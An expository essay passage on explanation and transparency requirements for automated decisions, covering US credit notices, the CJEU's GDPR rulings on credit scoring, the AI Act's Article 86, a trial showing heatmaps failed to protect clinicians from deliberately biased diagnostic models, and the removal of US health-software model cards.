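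Notices can still help expose deliberate discrimination. If two people with similar finances get different decisions, their notices may show that the lender's stated reasons don't account for the difference. If a notice lists purchases at a particular kind of store, a lawyer can ask why the lender used that factor and whom it affects. A notice that lists only "purchasing history" makes this much harder. So specific reasons became more important when the CFPB removed disparate-impact claims. A year earlier, it had withdrawn the circular that most clearly required lenders to give such reasons.

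Even better explanations would not replace the old disparate-impact rule. Blattner and colleagues asked companies to find the inputs that contributed most to racial disparities and drop a few of them. This made the models much less accurate and hardly any fairer. Automated searches across many possible models worked better because they could adjust many inputs at once and account for fairness from the start. The disparate-impact rule gave lenders an incentive to look for alternative models, but a lender can meet its duty to give reasons without comparing its model with any other.

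Some lenders will still have to check for disparate impact. The Supreme Court recognized disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so the change matters most for credit unrelated to housing, such as credit cards and car loans. State laws may also apply. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the association's argument that the rule pushes lenders toward decisions based on race, which federal law forbids.

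## The European right to an explanation

US lenders must send their reasons when they refuse credit, but in the European Union a person generally has to ask why an automated system turned her down. She would ask under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR entitled her to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, settled the question in February 2025.

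### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her not creditworthy even for that amount.

CK went to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company had provided her score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It sued, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from having to tell her more. The information it sent showed that she had very good credit. According to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a Vienna judge later saw clear signs that this information was false, because the assessment behind the refusal had reached the opposite result.

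There may be an innocent reason, such as two scores calculated for different purposes. But the short, readable explanation CK received was apparently for a different score from the one that lost her the contract.

In October 2019 a federal court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR. That decision became final, but the company told CK nothing more. She asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, and the city refused because it thought the company had already done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert listed four things:

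- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the company had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

To let CK check the answer, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires.

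### What the company must explain

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to get the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, because its main purpose is to let the person contest the decision, as Article 22 allows.

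A company therefore can't meet the requirement by sending a complex formula or a detailed account of every step in the calculation. It also can't refuse to explain a decision because its system is too complicated. The US consumer finance agency took the same position on credit models until it withdrew its guidance in 2025. The European position is harder to withdraw because the ruling binds national courts in similar cases, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

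The court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A statement such as "you would have passed with €200 more income a month" can be accurate even for an opaque model, and an authority can check it by rerunning the application with the higher income. But it doesn't necessarily reveal why the company refused the applicant, and the American credit study found that the changes leading to approval often differ from the reasons for refusal. A woman whose address counted against her might learn only that she would have been approved with a higher income. A company that told her nothing else would risk breaking the law, because she must also be able to understand which of her data it used.

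The court did not adopt the expert's list, but it held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain any actual difference between the two results in CK's case.

### The dispute over whether the right existed

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of a particular decision. Recital 71 mentions such a right, but it is part of the preamble, which helps judges interpret the law and doesn't bind companies. The binding list of safeguards in Article 22 leaves the right out. On their reading, Article 15 entitles people only to a general description of how a system works, and trade secrets could limit even that.

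Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is "meaningful" only if it helps the person use her rights. Someone who knows only how a credit bureau calculates scores in general can't tell what went wrong with her own, so the right to contest a decision would be of little use to her.

The CJEU's reasoning is close to theirs. It found that Article 15 gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of both how the system works and the result it produced, and cited recital 71 in support. The sceptics were correct that no binding article uses the word "explanation". But Wachter had also helped develop counterfactual explanations as a way to inform people without revealing the model's inner workings, and the court's suggestion for credit profiles closely resembles them.

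### When a score counts as a decision

The right applies to decisions under Article 22, which covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Credit bureaus had argued that they only supply scores and that the bank or phone company makes the decision. If judges had accepted this, a refused borrower might have been unable to get an explanation from anyone, because the bureau would not have owed her one and the bank may not know how the bureau calculated the score.

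The CJEU (2023) closed this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that had given a loan applicant only a broad outline of its method. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The law firm Pinsent Masons writes that the judges were influenced by the fact that SCHUFA was best placed to explain the result.

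Whether a score counts as a decision still depends on how its buyer uses it. If a bank treats the score as one factor among several, it may not count, much as New York's hiring law exempts software that an employer gives no more weight than an interview. The applicant usually can't see how much weight the bank gave the score.

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has made this harder for applicants. In April 2019 a mail-order company looked up a man's credit score, and in April 2021 he asked the credit bureau to explain it. The data protection authority and a lower court took his side. The lower court found that the company's system could automatically refuse payment by invoice or installments to customers with poor scores. In June 2026 the high court overturned that ruling because the lower court had not established that the company had actually made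 such a decision about him, only that it could have.

This reading of the GDPR is defensible, since a score that nobody acts on may have harmed no one. But it means customers need evidence about what happened inside one company before they can get an explanation from another. Five years after his first request, this customer still had no final answer.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law had generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a country can't decide the matter in advance for every case. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court must order at least partial disclosure.

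The British MP Liam Byrne wanted a similar arrangement when he asked Anthropic for a confidential copy of METR's report. Anthropic could refuse, whereas a credit bureau must comply with the authority. The authority's staff have a legal duty to keep what they learn secret.

Consumers may still learn less than they want. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on a consumer law blog, stresses that they have no direct right to see how a bureau weights their data. It calls the ruling a first step, because somebody outside the company will at least see the weights.

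Within two weeks, Austria's data protection authority told the financial industry in a circular that a general description of credit scoring would probably not be enough and that an explanation must deal with the individual case (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). It warned that companies could be fined for withholding an explanation or failing to cooperate.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. It covers decisions in which a person has the final word, which the GDPR often doesn't. If a recruiter rejects an applicant after reading software's ranking of candidates, the GDPR may not apply because a human decided, but Article 86 could.

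| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | Those a machine makes alone, including scores that others rely on heavily | Those based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system, even if a person decides |
| How serious | Legal or similarly significant effects | The same, and the person believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who must explain | The organization responsible for processing the data, such as a credit bureau | The organization that used the system, such as an employer |
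| What it must explain | The procedure and principles it actually applied to her data | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |

The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers most of the sensitive uses that the AI Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring. It excludes systems that manage critical infrastructure, such as electricity networks, and AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product. Other EU or national laws can also restrict the right. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR still governs explanations of fully automated loan refusals.

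An employer that bought its software may not know why the software ranked an applicant low. The employer could truthfully tell her that the ranking was one of three things the recruiter considered and that she was rejected mainly because of limited experience. She would learn what part the software played in the decision, but perhaps not why it ranked her low.

It is arguable when Article 86 starts to apply. Most of the AI Act began to apply on August 2, 2026, and Article 86 is in a chapter on enforcement, separate from the duties for high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment postponed those duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses. They include the duty under Article 26(11) to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* reports that the deal set a fixed date for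 this duty. A job applicant could claim that she already has the right to an explanation, but the employer could answer that the high-risk rules don't apply to its system yet. She also may not know that the employer used such a system. Article 86 is unlikely to help many people before December 2027.

### Proposals to change the GDPR

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR itself in November 2025, in a separate package that has not become law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would abandon Article 22's approach, which is to prohibit automated decisions with limited exceptions. A company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made it. The proposal would also give companies more grounds to refuse requests for access to data. That change may matter more for explanations, because the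 right to an explanation is part of the right of access.

National governments seemed less keen on the first change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported with approval that an early draft of their joint position appeared to drop it. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, the preamble of a later draft restated that people have a right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed on their position on October 21, 2026.

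The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Until a new law takes effect, Articles 15 and 22 apply as the CJEU interpreted them.

### How long it takes, and who uses it

CK won in a federal court in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce the decision when the CJEU ruled more than five years later. By then the phone contract would have cost her €640. The CJEU took three years, including 14 months waiting for the SCHUFA case. After its ruling, the Vienna court still had to decide what Dun & Bradstreet must tell her.

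In another case, recorded in the legal database JUSLINE, someone went to court because the data protection authority had not decided a complaint on time. The court suspended the case until the CJEU answered the questions about CK.

Later complaints may go faster now that the law is clearer. In August 2024, the campaign group noyb filed a complaint on someone's behalf against the credit bureau KSV1870 and an energy company. About a year later, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) upheld the complaint against KSV1870. It found that the bureau had breached Article 22 and failed to explain its logic, and ordered it to provide that explanation within four weeks.

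But companies and authorities still disagree about how much explanation is enough. In a case the highest administrative court decided in December 2025, a company had expanded its explanation during the proceedings, but the authority argued that it still fell short. The court did not treat the new explanation as ending the dispute, according to *RS Vwgh 2025/12/17 Ro 2023/04/0029* (2025).

These disputes also suggest that people may need legal help to enforce the right. CK and the mail-order customer had lawyers, and noyb represented the person who complained about KSV1870. Few people would hire a lawyer over a €10 phone contract or the option to pay by invoice, which supports Edwards and Veale's doubts about how many people can use an explanation. Some people may get a satisfactory answer directly from a company, and those cases would not appear in court records.

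The Datenschutzbehörde (2026), which people can turn to for free, reported a noticeable increase in complaints in 2025 and fewer staff to handle them. The increase covers all kinds of data protection complaints, so it doesn't show whether more people are asking for explanations.

### Who checks that an explanation is true

The Vienna court had warned that the right would be meaningless if companies could give false information that no one could check. The CJEU only partly solved this problem. CK can see her personal data and correct errors in it, and she can demand the credit profile the phone operator used. But she has no general right to the comparison scores the expert wanted, so she can't test for herself whether the company applied the rule it described.

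An authority or court can check whether a company's explanation is true. The GDPR lets data protection authorities demand all the information they need, and a company that claims trade secrecy has to hand over the disputed material. A company that sends a plausible but false explanation, and claims no secrecy, may escape this scrutiny because nobody has a reason to complain.

In many cases the authority could do a simple check by running the person's data through the system that produced the decision and seeing whether the result matches the explanation. For CK, this would have shown whether the good score came from the same calculation as the refusal. The authority could also alter the data that the company said were decisive and see whether the result changes. The ruling allows such tests but doesn't require them.

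### Errors that an audit would miss

CK noticed a problem that no auditor was looking for. A bias audit compares how a system treats groups, and she could have suffered the same error in a system that treated women and men identically. She found it because the company had to disclose some information about her, which she could compare with what had happened to her.

Rare errors are especially hard for auditors to find. Suppose a credit bureau has files on a million people and has confused 1,000 of them with someone else. An auditor who examines 500 files at random has a 39% chance of finding at least one mistake, and may correctly report that 99.9% of the files are in order. But each of the 1,000 people could spot the mistake by looking at their own file.

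Access to the data is enough for mix-ups like these, and people in the EU had that right before the debate about explanations began. A person needs an explanation when the data are right but the company has used them wrongly, or has used something the person didn't expect to count. That may have happened to CK, whose complaint was about two conflicting results rather than a wrong address or birth date.

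One person's complaint can also help people who never complain, which partly answers Edwards and Veale's objection that the right belongs only to individuals. CK's case ended Austria's general exemption for trade secrets and set a standard for companies across the EU that make such decisions.

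## Explanations shown to doctors

A doctor is better placed than a loan applicant to judge an explanation, because she knows medicine and can examine the patient. Many oversight rules rely on this, on the assumption that a clinician who sees a bad reason will ignore the prediction that came with it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it, as Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

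### A trial with deliberately biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomized experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged whether each case was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung condition).

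Each clinician saw nine cases online. The first two came without AI, to measure the clinicians' unaided accuracy. The next six came with an AI model's predictions. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a US agency's summary, describes the predictions in three of these six cases as systematically biased. The last case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see each prediction with a heatmap, an image showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. The other 231 saw only the predictions.

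One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmap highlighted signs of low bone density, which is common at that age but irrelevant to pneumonia. Jabbour and colleagues meant such faults to be obvious, and expected clinicians to notice them and disregard the predictions.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 73% |
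| Standard model | +2.9 points | About 76% |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points | About 77% |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | About 62% |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points | About 64% |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased models, and that difference was not statistically significant. If everyone finished, each group made about 2,000 judgments with the biased models, so a rough calculation gives a margin of error of about three points on the difference between the groups. The actual margin is somewhat wider because each clinician made several of those judgments. The trial therefore can't rule out a small benefit from heatmaps, but a benefit large enough to cancel the harm is very unlikely.

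Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients did not have, according to The Hospitalist. It also lists the study's main limits, including that participants were younger than average and answered a web survey, where nobody's health depended on the answer. The participants were also the clinicians who make treatment decisions, and other specialists might understand heatmaps better. A radiologist, for instance, might have seen sooner that bone density was irrelevant to the diagnosis.

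### When explanations help

Most later studies found that a good model helps clinicians, but their results differ on whether an explanation adds anything. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rated only eight studies, about 16% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but that further gain could be due to chance.

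In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tried a richer kind of explanation. Their model estimated a fetus's age from an ultrasound image by comparing parts of the image with images from its training data, and showed those images to the user. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, made estimates without AI, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the explanation as well. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 and then to 14.3, but the last improvement was again too small to distinguish from chance.

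The averages hid large differences between people. One participant agreed with the model 49% of the time without explanations and 98% with them, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some made larger errors with explanations than without. Nothing that Nicolson and colleagues knew about the participants beforehand, including their age and experience, predicted who would benefit. Explanations made participants slightly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

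In that study, clinicians usually erred by trusting the model too little. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by copying it. They also hadn't trained for the task, since they normally measure a fetus rather than judge its age by eye. Explanations that make clinicians follow a model more often are useful when the model is better than they are, but dangerous when it is biased, like the one in Jabbour's trial.

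Studies that include only correct AI advice can't show whether explanations protect patients, because anything that persuades people to agree with the AI will look like an improvement. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit from explanations, but it tested only cases where the AI was right.

Stronger evidence for explanations comes from studies where the AI was sometimes wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes one in which clinicians who received explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Senoner and colleagues (2024) found that radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when the AI highlighted the areas behind its prediction. They were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule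 it when it was wrong.

The radiologists may have done so much better than the clinicians in Jabbour's trial because their task was different. A radiologist can check the model's answer by looking for a lesion in the highlighted spot. When the heatmap highlights bones, a hospital doctor can't use it to check whether the patient has pneumonia. She has to work out that the model is using bone density as a sign of age, conclude that its prediction is worthless, and then make the diagnosis without it.

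Clinicians may find it hard to set aside a prediction once they have seen it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), another review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%. The radiologists received no explanations, so the experiment shows only how much lost accuracy explanations would have to prevent.

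Over-reliance varies by task and profession, though. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* is a 2026 pilot study whose participants were mostly nurses. They accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although on average they reported trusting these less than the correct ones. The researchers contrast this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI but relied on it more when it was right.

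### The argument for validation

Two years before Jabbour's trial, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) against relying on explanations. They thought clinicians could not reliably use current methods to decide whether to trust a particular prediction, and that rigorous validation would protect patients more directly. Validation means comparing a model's predictions with what turned out to be true, both for new patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data and for patients elsewhere.

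They argue partly that post-hoc explanations only approximate what a model does, as the laboratory tests showed. They also argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes how the model reached its answer, not whether the answer is correct. A doctor who sees a heatmap over the lower part of a lung may assume that the model responded to the cloudy patch she would look for. But the heatmap shows only which area affected the model's answer, and the model may have responded to something else there.

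An explanation can be falsely reassuring. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) acknowledges, despite its defence of these explanations, that some methods produced reassuring explanations for untrained models, and that explanations containing no information could win about as much trust as real ones.

Validation would easily have exposed the biased pneumonia model. Suppose a hospital tests it on 100 patients aged 80 or older, of whom 30 have pneumonia, and the model flags 90. At least 60 of those are false alarms, and a table of errors by age would show the fault without anyone having to interpret a heatmap. In Jabbour's trial, withholding the biased models from clinicians would have prevented a drop in accuracy of about 11 percentage points, while adding heatmaps prevented about two points of that drop.

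But a hospital finds only the errors it tests for. If it had reported a single error rate for patients of all ages, it might have missed the fault. A model can also become less accurate after the tests, such as when the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to admit different patients. Explanations can help people choose what to test, as they did for the developers who found that their religion classifier relied on the word "Posting".

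### Where the defenders disagree

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations don't replicate a model's reasoning, may miss its reliance on irrelevant patterns, and can't justify its output on their own. They also want detailed monitoring of medical AI after hospitals start using it, so they don't dispute that validation is necessary. They disagree with the critics about three things.

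- **Whether an explanation must match the model's reasoning to be useful.** Hatherley and colleagues say it need not, because scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false. They cite an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model would respond to different inputs. A doctor who can do this has some grounds for deciding how much weight to give the model.
- **What standard to apply.** Human experts also give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgment, and those reasons can be biased and inspire too much confidence. Hatherley and colleagues see no reason to hold software to a higher standard.
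- **What to conclude from mixed results.** The critics treat the failures as a reason not to rely on explanations. Hatherley and colleagues treat them as a reason to find out when explanations work and to change how clinicians use them. A hospital could make doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, or wait 30 seconds for it.

The comparison with human experts is the weakest of these arguments. A doctor can question a colleague about a strange reason but can't question a heatmap. A colleague's mistakes affect that colleague's own patients, while a faulty model can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that buys it. The argument from mixed results is stronger, because the radiologists who found lung lesions got better at rejecting wrong predictions.

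Hatherley and colleagues don't discuss Jabbour's trial, which tested the situation where their case is weakest. Explanations can help a specialist catch a mistake about one patient when she can check the highlighted evidence. That doesn't show that a busy doctor will use them to recognize a model that is biased against a whole group. A law that relies on clinicians to recognize such bias needs better evidence than either side has produced.

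### A federal label for predictive tools

The United States has also required a different kind of transparency for nearly two years. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. In December 2023, it finalized the HTI-1 rule, which required developers of certified software to disclose information about the predictive tools they supplied with that software, such as an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

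According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an article on a physician's blog, developers have had to make 31 "source attributes" of each tool available to its users since January 2025. These attributes include who built and funded the tool, which patients it is meant for, its known risks, its training data, how it was validated, how well it performs, and how the developer will monitor it. The government called this set of information a "model card". Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

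A model card is quite different from an explanation of a prediction. A nurse might learn from a sepsis tool's explanation that low blood pressure had raised a patient's score, but not how often the tool is wrong. The model card might show the hospital that the developer had tested the tool only on adults and that it missed a third of cases, but it can't show whether the tool is wrong about this patient. A hospital can use the card to reject a tool before any patient depends on it, but only if the developer ran suitable tests and reported them honestly. HTI-1 required disclosure but, like New York's hiring law, set no minimum level of performance.

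ONC proposed abolishing the model cards in a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. The proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The final rule, released on October 26, 2026, removes only 14, but it eliminates the model cards and the risk management duty, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The change takes effect on December 28, 2026, and developers must comply with HTI-1 until then.

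ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and a federal anti-discrimination rule. It expects HTI-5 as a whole, most of which is unrelated to AI, to save $1.55 billion. A large majority of commenters on the model cards opposed removing them. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software.

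The commenters have the better argument about who needs the information, since a doctor treating a patient has little use for a description of training data. But counting the clinicians who opened the cards or the people who defended them doesn't show whether the cards protected anyone. Better evidence would be the number of hospitals that rejected, restricted or corrected a tool after reading its card. Nonalgorithmic also notes that the FDA doesn't review many of these tools, which leaves the discrimination rule as the only federal requirement for them. That rule might not catch a tool that works equally badly for everyone.

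Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to do so every time a developer updates a model. A large hospital system can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the developer offers.

Hospitals and insurers can also learn about a tool's faults by recording how often people overrule it. Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, is testing AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests in the first three months, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. Clinicians reversed more than half of the cases that the AI had not approved. They may not have been right every time, and the system may be designed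 to send them doubtful cases. But the gap is large enough to justify checking the software, and people can find it by comparing approval rates, without explanations of individual decisions.
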